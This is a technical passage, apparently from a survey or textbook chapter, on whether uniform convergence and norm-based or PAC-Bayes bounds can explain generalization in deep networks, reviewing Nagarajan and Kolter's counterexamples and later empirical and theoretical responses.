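Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, turned such observations into requirements for a bound. It should be small, depend on width and depth as the error does, and grow with the proportion of false labels. It should also apply to the network that ordinary training produces, not only to a compressed or noisy copy. They knew of no bound that met all four requirements. They added a fifth, largely overlooked in earlier work, that the bound should fall as fast as the error does when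 the training set grows.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

To test the fifth requirement, Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes. The networks had five layers and a width of 1,024, like the worked example in the previous section. Training used stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 1 and stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. This stopping rule keeps γ at 10 for every n, so the bounds for different training sets are comparable.

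The test error fell as n^−0.43, where n is the training set size. The spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues and its PAC-Bayes version by Neyshabur and colleagues, both computed with the initial weights as reference matrices, rose as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error fell about 2.7-fold and the bounds rose about 4.8-fold, so the ratio of bound to error grew about 13-fold. An error in the bounds' constant factors would not change this growth.

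The estimate that a norm bound needs 28 billion images to be informative in the five-layer example assumes that the norms stay the same as the training set grows. If the bound rises as n^0.68, no amount of data makes it informative.

Weight-count bounds follow the test error more closely. A VC bound falls roughly as 1/√n, so ten times the data lowers it 3.2-fold, close to the measured 2.7-fold drop in test error. But it falls at that rate for any network and any dataset, so the agreement does little to explain why this network generalizes.

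### Which norms grow

Most of the growth comes from the product of the spectral norms, which grew about in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their initial values, which grew at least as fast as n^0.4. These rates roughly account for the total. If the product of five spectral norms grows as n, each norm grows as about n^0.2 on average. The PAC-Bayes version divides the distance by the spectral norm, which leaves a factor of about n^0.2. With the factor 1/√n, the exponent is 1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The growth was strongest in the first layer.

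Measuring distance from zero instead of from the initial weights did not solve the problem, because in a network of width 256 that distance also grew, as n^0.42, once n exceeded about 8,000. Another option is to measure from the centre of all the weight settings that training could reach from the same start. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this by training two networks from the same initial weights on separate samples. The distance between the trained networks grew with n in much the same way, and any ball that contains both must have a radius of at least half that distance. Even networks trained on the same images in a different order ended up further apart as n grew.

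Yet all the networks on the straight line between two such solutions had the same test error as the solutions. The growing distance therefore seems to reflect differences that hardly affect performance on new data, but a norm bound still increases with the full distance.

The result depends on the training settings, as these experiments by Nagarajan and Kolter show:

| Setting | Test error after ten times the data | Bounds after ten times the data |
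|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batch size 1, γ = 10 | × 0.37 | × 4.8 |
| Same networks, γ = median margin | × 0.37 | × 3.0 |
| Same shape, batch size 32 | × 0.36 | × 0.59 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | × 0.45 | × 0.86 |

If γ is set to the median margin, half the training images count as errors, so the bounds on test error are already at least 50%. The bounds still grow with n, because the median margin rises only as n^0.2. With γ = 10, they rose even faster at widths of 128 and 2,000, by factors of 8.7 and 6.2.

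Larger batches make the bounds behave better, probably because the weight updates are less noisy. At batch size 32, which is closer to normal practice than batch size 1, the bounds fall as n grows, but more slowly than the test error. At that rate, halving the bound takes about 20 times as much data, while halving the error takes about five times as much.

The bounds also fail to follow the test error when the number of examples is fixed and the batch size changes. With 16,384 training images, increasing the batch size lowered the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, while the test error rose slightly.

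The cross-entropy loss used in these experiments has no minimum at finite weights, so the norms could grow simply because training has further to run. When Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the test with squared error, which does not have this property, the distance and the product of spectral norms still both grew at a rate of at least n^0.3, while the test loss fell as n^−0.38.

### Ranking thousands of networks

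The sample-size experiment changes one quantity at a time for one kind of network. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on a much larger collection of networks. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3^7 = 2,187 combinations. Including repetitions and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, they trained over 10,000 networks.

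The researchers stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss would predict which networks generalize. Even so, the small remaining differences in loss predicted the generalization gap better than the Frobenius norm of the weights did.

The comparison uses Kendall's rank correlation, τ. A pair of networks agrees if the network with the larger measure also has the larger generalization gap. τ is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying a measure by any positive constant leaves τ unchanged, so τ is a fair test of the constant-factor defence.

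A high τ can still be misleading. A measure that reflected depth perfectly but was random with respect to everything else would score τ = 0.36 on these networks, because depth has a large effect. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within groups of three networks that differ in a single setting, then averaged over the groups and the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this average, called Ψ.

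These are some of their results, with columns for two individual settings:

| Measure | τ, all pairs | Ψ | Depth only | Dropout only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC-dimension bound | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| PAC-Bayes sharpness bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
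| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The VC-dimension bound changes only with the architecture, and it grows with depth and width, whereas the deeper and wider networks had smaller gaps. The spectral bound does worse, with a τ of −0.54, which means it ranks about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. Its correlation with the gap is negative for all seven settings. Using zero matrices instead of the initial weights as the reference improved the score but left it negative.

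Dropout usually narrows the gap between training and test error, but in these experiments it also increased the norms, so the bound rose as the gap shrank. This undermines the idea that the networks generalized well because their spectral complexity was low, though it does not contradict the theorem.

The path norm was the best of the weight norms, with a positive correlation for all seven settings. Sharpness measures scored highest. They measure how much one can disturb the weights before the training error rises to 10%. The best of them uses the most damaging disturbance, with each weight's change limited in proportion to its size, and ranks about 74% of all pairs correctly. Valle-Pérez and Louis point out, however, that no rigorous theorem explains why this measure works so well.

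Jiang and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study, including its use of small convolutional networks and its restriction to image classification. They also did not vary the size of the training set or the share of false labels, the two changes that relate most directly to what a network learns from its data.

### Averages and worst cases

A measure can do well on average and still fail every time in a particular setting. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory should be judged by its weakest prediction, so they evaluated measures by their worst case instead of their average.

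They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect: learning rate, width, depth, training set size or dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). For each setting they trained ten networks with different random seeds, which gives 100 pairs of networks per comparison. The sign error is the share of those pairs in which the measure and the generalization gap change in opposite directions, so random guessing would score 0.5. They dropped comparisons where the gaps differed too little to distinguish from noise.

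"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" reports that, across 1.6 million evaluations of 24 measures, "no existing complexity measure has better robust sign-error than a coin flip". Every measure was wrong for all random seeds in at least one comparison.

This is a severe standard, since one odd comparison among thousands is enough to fail a measure. Dziugaite and colleagues treat it as a starting point and look for the conditions under which each measure fails:

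- **Training set size:** Most measures moved in the right direction. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
- **Depth:** Many measures failed in most comparisons. One PAC-Bayes sharpness measure worked well for a change from three layers to four and failed completely for a change from four to five.
- **Width:** Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons survived the noise filter, because changing the width hardly changed the gap. All the measures still had a worst-case error close to 1.
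- **Learning rate:** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

The last result seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which the spectral bound and the distance from the initial weights both had strong negative correlations with the gap when the learning rate changed. The two studies trained different populations of networks. For example, most of the earlier networks used dropout, and the later ones did not. A correlation measured on one population may therefore be weak evidence about another. In both studies, the path norm performed fairly well on average and spectral measures performed poorly.

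### Small changes in training, large changes in the measure

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures computed from trained weights are fragile, meaning that small changes in training alter them drastically but barely affect the test error. Their main example is the path norm, the most successful norm in the two earlier studies. Their version squares the weights along each path and divides by n before taking the square root.

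In one experiment, a ResNet-50 was trained on between 100 and 50,000 FashionMNIST images. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the number of images grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fluctuated around 0.1. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error curves were similar in all three cases.

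The effect of false labels on a norm can also reverse with the learning rate. Zhang and Louis used stochastic gradient descent with momentum to train networks on 10,000 images, replacing a growing share of the labels with false ones. As that share grew, the path norm fell at a learning rate of 0.001 and rose at 0.1. This weakens the case for norms as measures of how hard a dataset is. The correlation that Bartlett and colleagues reported for AlexNet was for a different norm and came from a single learning rate.

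A PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10.

Linear regression with more weights than examples suggests where the reversals come from. Many weight vectors fit the data, and the training method determines which one it finds. Suppose it finds the one with the smallest p-norm, for p between 1 and 2. Zhang and Louis cite their earlier result that, as n grows, the r-norm of this solution keeps changing in one direction if r is below 2(p − 1) and levels off if r is above it. The sum of the magnitudes of the weights (r = 1) therefore changes steadily when p = 2 and levels off when p = 1.2. So the same norm can follow different curves on the same data, depending on which p-norm the training method minimizes. They suggest that something similar happens in deep networks but have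 not proved it.

One objection is that a good measure should react to the optimizer, because the optimizer affects generalization. Zhang and Louis agree that it should when the learned function changes in a way that matters. Comparisons between Adam and stochastic gradient descent cannot settle this point, because two networks with equal test error may still have learned different functions.

Zhang and Louis's strongest argument compares training runs that produce exactly the same function. Many modern networks contain normalization layers, which rescale signals so that multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the output. For such networks, they prove that any run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay can be matched by a second run with an exponentially growing learning rate and adjusted weight decay. At every step t, the second run computes the same function with weights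 α^−t times as large, where α is slightly below 1. With α = 0.9999, the weights are 22,000 times as large after 100,000 steps. Any measure based on the raw size of the weights grows accordingly, though both runs have the same test error.

Jiang and colleagues absorbed the normalization into the weights of the neighbouring layer before computing their measures. This should cancel the inflation, because the normalization divides by a quantity that grows with the weights, but it would not remove the differences between optimizers.

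Zhang and Louis quantify fragility by taking pairs of runs whose test errors differ by at most 1, 2 or 5 percentage points and computing the typical factor by which a measure differs between the two runs. Path norms, spectral distances and standard PAC-Bayes measures vary widely. The number of weights does not vary, but only because training cannot change it, so stability alone is a poor reason to trust a measure.

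### What a correlation can show

Valle-Pérez and Louis propose seven criteria for a theory of generalization, four on how its predictions should change and three on their quality. Their verdicts on three families of bounds, from 2020, were:

| Criterion | VC-dimension | Norms and margins | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with the difficulty of the data | no | yes | yes |
| Follows the size of the training set | no | mixed | yes |
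| Reflects differences between architectures | no | mixed | mixed |
| Reflects differences between training methods | no | mixed | yes |
| Below 1 and close to the true error | no | no | mixed |
| Practical to compute | yes | yes | mixed |
| Backed by a theorem whose assumptions hold | yes | yes | mixed |

They are stricter than Nagarajan and Kolter about how a bound should depend on training set size. They count the VC bound's fixed rate as a failure because measured errors fall more slowly on harder datasets. Later experiments by Zhang and Louis also cast doubt on two entries in the first row, those for norms and sharpness.

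Valle-Pérez and Louis reject both the average and the worst case as a universal standard for judging bounds, because how much each criterion matters depends on what the bound is used for. Someone searching for a good architecture needs a bound that follows the test error across architectures, while someone deciding whether to collect more data needs one that follows it as the training set grows.

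The first four criteria concern correlation, which is better at ruling out an explanation than at confirming one. If a bound rises while the gap falls, the change in the bound cannot explain the change in the gap. If the two move together, the bound still may not explain the gap. For instance, changing the learning rate might lower the norm and thereby the gap, or it might lower both separately.

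Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these cases by fixing up to two settings and asking how much information a measure still gives about which of two networks has the larger gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best sharpness measure scored 0.054 and the path norm 0.024. For comparison, the true gap with random noise of 5 percentage points added scored 0.050. The spectral bound scored 0.036, more than the path norm, because this test ignores the direction of the relationship. Much of the information the spectral bound gives comes from depth.

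A support vector machine finds the linear classifier with the largest margin. Dziugaite and colleagues note that the length of its weight vector can give a good bound on its error. But rescaling the vector changes no prediction, so the length cannot cause the low error. It is a by-product of the data and the training rule, and it predicts the error only if neither changes.

Testing whether a quantity affects the test error requires changing the quantity itself. One way is to penalize it during training, but Jiang and colleagues warn that the penalty may make training harder or duplicate a bias the optimizer already has, so a negative result would prove little. The exponential learning rate changes the size of the weights more cleanly, and it leaves the error unchanged.

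Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, instead changed a property of the network's internal signals. In a network that generalizes well, images that produce similar signals in the last hidden layer tend to have the same label. When they destroyed this arrangement, the network still classified every training image correctly but no longer generalized.

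## Where uniform convergence itself fails

Most bounds that use a network's trained weights still limit the generalization gap for a whole class of functions at once, such as all networks with the same spectral complexity. These bounds are very large, and some grow with the size of the training set, perhaps because the classes are badly chosen. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed learning problems in which even the best possible class gives a bound close to 1, although training returns a classifier that is almost always right.

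### The smallest class that covers training

A smaller function class gives a smaller uniform convergence bound, but the class has to contain whatever function training returns. The smallest such class contains only the functions that training returns on typical data.

Write h_S for the function that a training method returns on a training set S. Choose a collection T of training sets that together have probability at least 1 − δ, and ignore the rest as untypical. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is the smallest ε for which some choice of T satisfies

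|true error of h_S − error of h_S on S*| ≤ ε, for every S and S* in T.

This definition evaluates each function on every typical training set, including those it was not trained on. Uniform convergence requires this because the bound must hold for the same class whichever training set is drawn. Any class that contains these functions, such as a norm ball, gives a bound at least as large.

Nobody could compute this bound in practice, because that would require knowing the data distribution and training on every typical dataset. It is still useful as a lower limit, because if it is vacuous, no better choice of norm can help.

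### A linear classifier that stores noise

Nagarajan and Kolter's simplest example has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has a few signal coordinates and p noise coordinates, with p much larger than n. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so it determines the label. The noise part z is a Gaussian vector independent of the label. Each of its coordinates has variance 32/p, so its squared length is close to 32.

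Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step to raise y·f(x) on every example. The resulting weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Its signal part is 2nu, and its noise part is Σ y_j z_j, which includes the noise of every training example.

For every input, the signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4n‖u‖² = 4 to the margin y·f(x). On training example i, the stored noise contributes ‖z_i‖², or about 32, plus the products of z_i with the noise of the other examples. Those products add up to a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(n/p), which is 1.6 for n = 60,000 and p = 24 million. On a new example, the stored noise contributes only the random part, because the new example's own noise is not in the sum.

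| Input | Signal | Stored noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1.6 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1.6 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 ± 1.6 | about −28 |

The classifier gets every training example right. It errs on a new example only if the random part falls below −4, which happens about 0.6% of the time. But if we reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training set, it gets every example wrong.

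Nagarajan and Kolter's Theorem 3.1 makes this precise. For any ε > 0 and any δ below 1/4, if p is at least a constant times the larger of n ln(n/δ) and n ln(1/ε), then the generalization gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, while the tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. The proof's constants require about a billion noise coordinates at n = 60,000, although the calculation above shows the same behaviour with 24 million.

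The ordinary margin bound for linear classifiers also fails here. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36, so the main term 2BR/(γ√n) is about 1.9 for every n. The theorem shows that describing the weights more precisely than by their length would not repair the bound, since its class already contains only the weight vectors that training produces on typical data.

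### Why the bad datasets cannot be discarded

Let S′ be the training set S with every noise vector negated. A fresh sample will almost never look like S′, which is why the classifier generalizes, but this does not make S′ one of the atypical training sets that the bound may ignore.

A Gaussian vector and its negative are equally likely, so S′ is as likely a training set as S. The function learned from S′ has S as its bad dataset, so training sets come in pairs, each bad for the function learned from the other. The bound may discard only a fraction δ of the total probability, but excluding the bad dataset of every remaining function would mean discarding one member of nearly every pair, or about half of the total probability.

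The proof counts the ways in which this could go wrong for a random S:

- S is not in T, with probability at most δ.
- S′ is not in T, also with probability at most δ, because S′ has the same distribution as S.
- h_S has a true error above ε, with probability at most δ.
- h_S gets some example in S′ right, with probability at most 2δ/3.

These probabilities add up to less than 4δ, so at δ = 0.05 none of the events happens for at least 80% of training sets. For any such S, the function h_S has true error at most ε but error 1 on S′, and S and S′ are both in T. The bound must therefore be at least 1 − ε.

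The union bound was meant to deal with unlucky training sets like these, but here no small set of exceptions can include the unlucky training sets of every function. Bounds that take a different value for each trained network, such as norm-based bounds, have the same problem. Nagarajan and Kolter show that for most training sets S, the bound's value for the trained network h_S must still be large enough to cover the gap between its error on S′ and its test error.

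Setting the noise weights to zero would give a classifier with very few weights, a small true error and a good bound. But the theorem implies that no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier.

### A ReLU network on two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the same effect in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions, with one class distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.1. They trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, with batches of 64, until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. The training sets ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, and the test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

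The bad dataset is made by moving each training point straight out or in to the other sphere and giving it that sphere's label. Each class is uniform on its sphere, so the new dataset is as likely as the original. The network, trained only on the original points, misclassified every moved point, even when there were about 60,000 of them.

Plots of the decision boundary suggest why. Around a training point, the boundary bulges so far that both spheres fall on that point's side. Around a random point, it usually runs correctly between the spheres. Moving a training point to the other sphere shifts it by only 0.1, so it stays inside the bulge. A new point is typically about 1.4 away from any given training point, so it rarely lands in one.

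The errors here come from experiments rather than a proof, but given those errors, the pairing argument works as before. Nagarajan and Kolter also fully prove the failure for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, where only the output weights are trained. In that example, the number of noise coordinates only has to grow in proportion to ln n, so the failure does not require more input dimensions than examples.

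Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that something similar happens in deep networks generally. They suggest that stochastic gradient descent finds a function that is simple on a large scale, which makes it generalize, but has many tiny irregularities near the training points, which spoil uniform convergence.

### The premises of the argument

The step from these examples to deep learning needs four premises:

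1. The bound limits the difference between training error and true error in both directions.
2. It applies to the function that training returns, through a class that does not depend on the training set.
3. Some change turns a typical training set into another that is equally likely.
4. The trained function fails on the changed set.

The argument relies on exact symmetries built into its examples, where negating the Gaussian noise or swapping the two uniform spheres leaves the data distribution unchanged. The distribution of photographs is unknown, so no one can check whether an altered version of CIFAR-10 is as likely as the original. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the tightest uniform convergence bound is vacuous for an image classifier.

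Even the sphere example depends on its settings. When the outer sphere has radius 2, the trained network separates the spheres perfectly and classifies every moved point correctly. With too many training examples for its width and input dimension, the network no longer misclassifies every moved point. Nagarajan and Kolter reply informally that practical bounds assume very little about the data, so they must also hold for other pairs of spheres, including a pair close enough together to fall inside the bulges. This seems right for existing bounds, but it applies only to bounds that ignore the distribution, so it is a weaker claim than the theorem.

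The examples also use no explicit regularization. Nagarajan and Kolter write that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with regularization such as weight decay. They regard that case as less central because the puzzle is that networks generalize even without explicit regularization.

### Bounds in one direction

In both examples, the learned function is better than its performance on the bad dataset suggests, so the gap does not undermine a guarantee of good performance. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, therefore describe the result as a limit on proving that a model is poor. The result shows that uniform convergence can underestimate a good model, and they argue that guarantees of good accuracy need a separate analysis.

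Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) explain in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that the argument cannot extend to one-sided bounds. Suppose a training method generalizes, and let T contain only the training sets on which it returns a function with small true error. Every function in the resulting class then has small true error, so none can have a true error far above its training error. The tightest one-sided bound is therefore small whenever the method generalizes.

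This rescues uniform convergence only in a formal sense, because to know that the one-sided bound is small, we must already know that the method generalizes, which the bound was supposed to show. Nagarajan and Kolter had acknowledged that their result does not cover one-sided bounds, but they add that existing proof techniques are effectively two-sided. The Rademacher argument, for instance, gives the same limit in both directions because random signs are symmetric. Nagarajan and Kolter also show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one direction, are no smaller than the tightest two-sided bound.

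### Bounding a stand-in for the learned function

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence can fail for the learned function h and apply it to a substitute Q instead. The gap of h is the sum of three terms:

(true error of h − true error of Q) + (gap of Q) + (training error of Q − training error of h).

A good substitute is close to h but retains less information about the training set. It makes more training errors, but it belongs to a class in which uniform convergence holds.

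A simple classification example illustrates Nagarajan and Kolter's idea. The inputs are random strings of, say, 100 bits, and the label is whether more than half of the bits are ones. The learned function classifies every string correctly except those obtained by flipping every bit of a training string. With 60,000 training examples, its true error is at most 60,000/2^100, which is practically zero. If we flip every bit in the training set and relabel the strings correctly, we get an equally likely dataset on which the function is almost always wrong.

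The substitute discards the first k bits of every training string and redraws them at random for each prediction. It errs on a flipped training string only if the redrawn bits match the originals, which has probability 2^−k. Its true error is the same as before on average, and its training error barely rises. Negrea and colleagues' bound limits the expected gap to 0.85 for k = 20 and 0.0008 for k = 30, so discarding 30 of the 100 bits is enough to make uniform convergence work.

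In this example the small gap was obvious from the start, so the substitute illustrates the method but proves nothing new about the learner. Negrea and colleagues also warn against substitutes that keep no information about the training data. Such a substitute is a single fixed predictor, for which uniform convergence holds trivially, and the three-term sum then just restates the gap. The method is informative only when the substitute lies between h itself and a fixed predictor, and the terms that compare h with Q have to be bounded with other tools.

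### Restricting the class to perfect fits

Another reply lets the class depend on the training set by including only functions with zero error on it. Nagarajan and Kolter's bad dataset then causes no problem, because a function that makes errors on it is excluded from the class when that dataset is the training set. This form of uniform convergence is old, and the union bound over functions with no training errors is an example.

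Researchers have tested uniform convergence on linear regression, where the best possible predictor is linear and label noise of variance σ² makes σ² the lowest achievable squared error. With more features than examples, many weight vectors, called interpolators, fit the noisy labels exactly. Gradient descent from zero finds the least-norm interpolator. In benign overfitting, which occurs under some conditions, the true error of this interpolator approaches σ² as the number of examples n grows, even though it has fitted all the noise. Because the training error is 0, a bound must be almost exactly σ² to explain this, and a bound of 2σ² would be too loose.

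Zhou and colleagues study a case with a few useful features and a very large number of weak "junk" features, which absorb the noise in the labels. Three ways of applying uniform convergence give different results as n grows:

| Class of predictors | Largest gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| All weight vectors no longer than the least-norm interpolator | grows without limit | σ² |
| Only the interpolators that training returns on typical data | at least 3σ² | σ² |
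| Interpolators no longer than the least-norm one | σ² | σ² |

The first two rows use the two-sided gap, which counts differences between training error and true error in either direction. The value 3σ² comes from pairing the training data with a copy whose junk features are negated, similar to Nagarajan and Kolter's construction. The interpolator learned from the copy fits the noise with the wrong sign on the original data, so each of its errors there is twice the noise. Its squared error on the original data is therefore 4σ², while its true error is σ², which gives a gap of 3σ². Zhou and colleagues expect the one-sided gap in the first row to grow without limit as well, but they do not prove it.

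The last row uses uniform convergence and gives the right answer. It also implies that if training finds an interpolator up to 10% longer than the shortest, its true error is at most 1.21σ² in the limit. In this problem, a short weight vector and a perfect fit together guarantee good predictions, but neither does alone.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. With high probability, every interpolator with a weight vector of length at most B has a true squared error of at most

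(1 + a small term) · B² · E‖x‖² / n,

where E‖x‖² is the average squared length of an input. Up to the small term, this is the square of BR/√n, the Rademacher complexity bound for linear classifiers. An earlier, more general result had the same form but, according to Zhou and colleagues, a leading factor of 200,000 log³ n, which is about 240 million for n = 40,000.

The bound, ‖w‖² E‖x‖²/n, is useful because the least-norm interpolator has a small enough norm. If the inputs' variance is spread over far more than n directions, that norm is at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/E‖x‖²), where w* is the best weight vector and σ is the standard deviation of the label noise. With σ = 1, ‖w*‖ = 1, E‖x‖² = 100 and n = 40,000, the norm is at most about 21, and the bound is 21² × 100/40,000 ≈ 1.10. The best achievable error is 1, so this norm-based uniform convergence bound is within about 10% of the true error,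 even though the predictor has fitted the noise in its training labels.

The proof requires Gaussian inputs, and Koehler and colleagues leave other distributions open. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021) provides some evidence beyond the linear case. It analyses models that apply fixed random nonlinear features to the input and train only the output weights. In a regime where the usual norm-ball bound grows without limit, the bound restricted to interpolators stays constant and is of the same order of magnitude as the true error. None of these results covers a deep network whose hidden layers are trained.

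### Where one-sided bounds fail too

Bartlett and Long show that one-sided bounds can also fail for least-norm interpolation. Their result covers any bound on the excess error (the true error minus the best achievable error) that depends only on the learned predictor, the sample size n and the confidence level δ. The bound must hold for a broad set of distributions and must not get much worse when the sample grows a little. It can be proved by uniform convergence or any other method.

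For every such formula, there are ordinary-looking distributions with Gaussian inputs where, for most values of n, the interpolator's excess error is at most a constant times 1/√n, but the formula stays above a fixed constant on at least half of the training sets.

The proof compares data whose inputs come from a finite pool of points, and so can repeat, with data whose inputs are Gaussian and never repeat. If we draw n examples from a pool of n points, about 37% of the points appear exactly once in the training set, and the interpolator reproduces the noisy label of each. When one of these inputs turns up again, its new label has fresh noise, so the expected squared error is 2σ² instead of σ². The excess error is therefore at least 0.37σ², however large n is.

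Merging repeated inputs and averaging their labels does not change the least-norm interpolator. After merging, the pool data look like a Gaussian sample with slightly adjusted label noise. The learned predictor therefore has the same distribution in both cases, and so does any formula computed from it. Since the formula must be large for the pool data, it must also be large for the Gaussian data, even though the interpolator predicts well there.

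This does not contradict the bound of Koehler and colleagues. They note that Bartlett and Long's formulas cannot use the training error or the noise level, and that these formulas bound the excess error rather than the generalization gap. Koehler and colleagues also assume Gaussian inputs. This assumption rules out the pool and provides information that the learned predictor does not contain.

### No formula is tight for every problem

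*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of argument to classification. The title is a reply to the study by Jiang and colleagues, which found no bound that was tight across thousands of networks. Gastpar and colleagues ask whether a better bound could be "uniformly tight", meaning close to the true error for every training method and every data distribution.

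Consider any formula that uses only the training set and the learned function. Let the class have VC-dimension D, and let the training set have at most D/2 examples. Draw the data as in the proof of the no-free-lunch theorem, from D shattered points with coin-toss labels. Now compare two learners:

- One has a fixed favourite function, which it returns whenever that function fits the training set. The favourite happens to be the true labeling, so its true error is 0.
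- The other returns a random function that fits the training set, so its true error is about 1/4 or more, as in the no-free-lunch proof.

In both cases the formula's input is a random labeling and a training set that agrees with it, so its estimate cannot depend on which learner was used. Its best estimate is halfway between the two learners' errors, which is off by at least about 1/8. For the 600-unit MNIST network, with n = 55,000 and a VC-dimension D of at least 156,800, the estimate is off by at least (D − n)/(4D) ≥ 0.16 for about half of the combinations of learner, labeling and training set.

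A more direct argument shows that a given bound can be large even for a function that makes no errors. Take a learner that returns, among the functions that fit the training set perfectly, the one with the smallest value of the bound. By the no-free-lunch theorem, this learner has a large true error on some distribution, so a valid bound must be large there. The true labeling function also fits the training set perfectly, so its bound is at least as large as that of the function the learner chose.

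A bound can also depend on the training method. Gastpar and colleagues show that if a method learns well on certain problems, then even a bound of this kind cannot be tight for it on every problem in the overparameterized setting. In one example, each input is a list of d whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the label is a weighted sum of them modulo 11. Any two different rules of this kind disagree on 10/11 of all inputs.

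Suppose there are n training examples, each a list of d > n numbers, and the learner prefers rules that use only the first n numbers. About 90% of the time, exactly one such rule fits the training set, whatever the labels are. The training error is then 0, but the true error is 0 if the real rule is one the learner prefers and 10/11 otherwise. For learners with this kind of bias, even an estimate that uses a complete description of the learning method fails to come within 0.45 of the true error at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss between the two possible errors.

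Modular sums are very different from image classification, although some networks can learn simple versions of them. Gastpar and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their theorems cover and about whether uniform tightness matters. Someone who wants to explain one network on one dataset may not care if a bound is loose for others.

The theorems still allow a bound to be tight for a given combination of training method and data distribution. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that authors state the distributions a bound is meant for or their assumptions about the training method.

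### What the theorem is often taken to prove

Some accounts of this work claim more than Nagarajan and Kolter proved. The survey by Leroux and colleagues credits them with proving that any uniform bound over a fixed set of functions "must be vacuous in deep learning", because such sets contain models that memorize random noise. Popular summaries describe the paper as proof that uniform convergence cannot explain generalization in neural networks. Nagarajan and Kolter wrote "may be unable" in their title, and their theorem concerns two-sided bounds for specially constructed problems.

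The survey's explanation applies to a different result, the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues, which show that the class of all weight settings can memorize noise. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the class contains only functions with a true error of at most ε. Uniform convergence still fails there because these functions do badly on particular datasets that are as likely as any other.

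A fixed class can also give a small bound, even for the two spheres. Classifiers that compare the length of the input with a threshold have a VC-dimension of 1, and one of them separates the spheres perfectly. With 65,000 examples, the VC bound on their generalization gap is about 0.03. The trained network of 100,000 hidden units is not in this class, because its boundary bulges around the training points. Using the small bound would require replacing the network with a simpler classifier or showing by other means that the bulges rarely affect its predictions.

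## Bounds that are not vacuous and what they give up

Most small bounds for deep learning come from replacing the trained network with something easier to bound. One way is to add random noise to its weights. If the network still works with the noise, the exact weights did not matter much, and a bound only has to account for the rough region of weight space that training found.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

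PAC-Bayes bounds use two probability distributions over the functions in a class. One must choose the prior P before seeing the training data, while the posterior Q can depend on the data in any way. The bound covers a randomized classifier, which draws a fresh function from Q for every prediction. Its complexity term is the KL divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over functions h drawn from Q.

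This is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on functions that are unlikely under P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

The lower-case kl compares two error rates and is defined as kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)). It is at least 2(p − q)², so the gap between the two error rates is at most the square root of half the right-hand side. If Q puts all its probability on one function f, then KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(f)), and the bound becomes the union bound with unequal shares of the failure probability.

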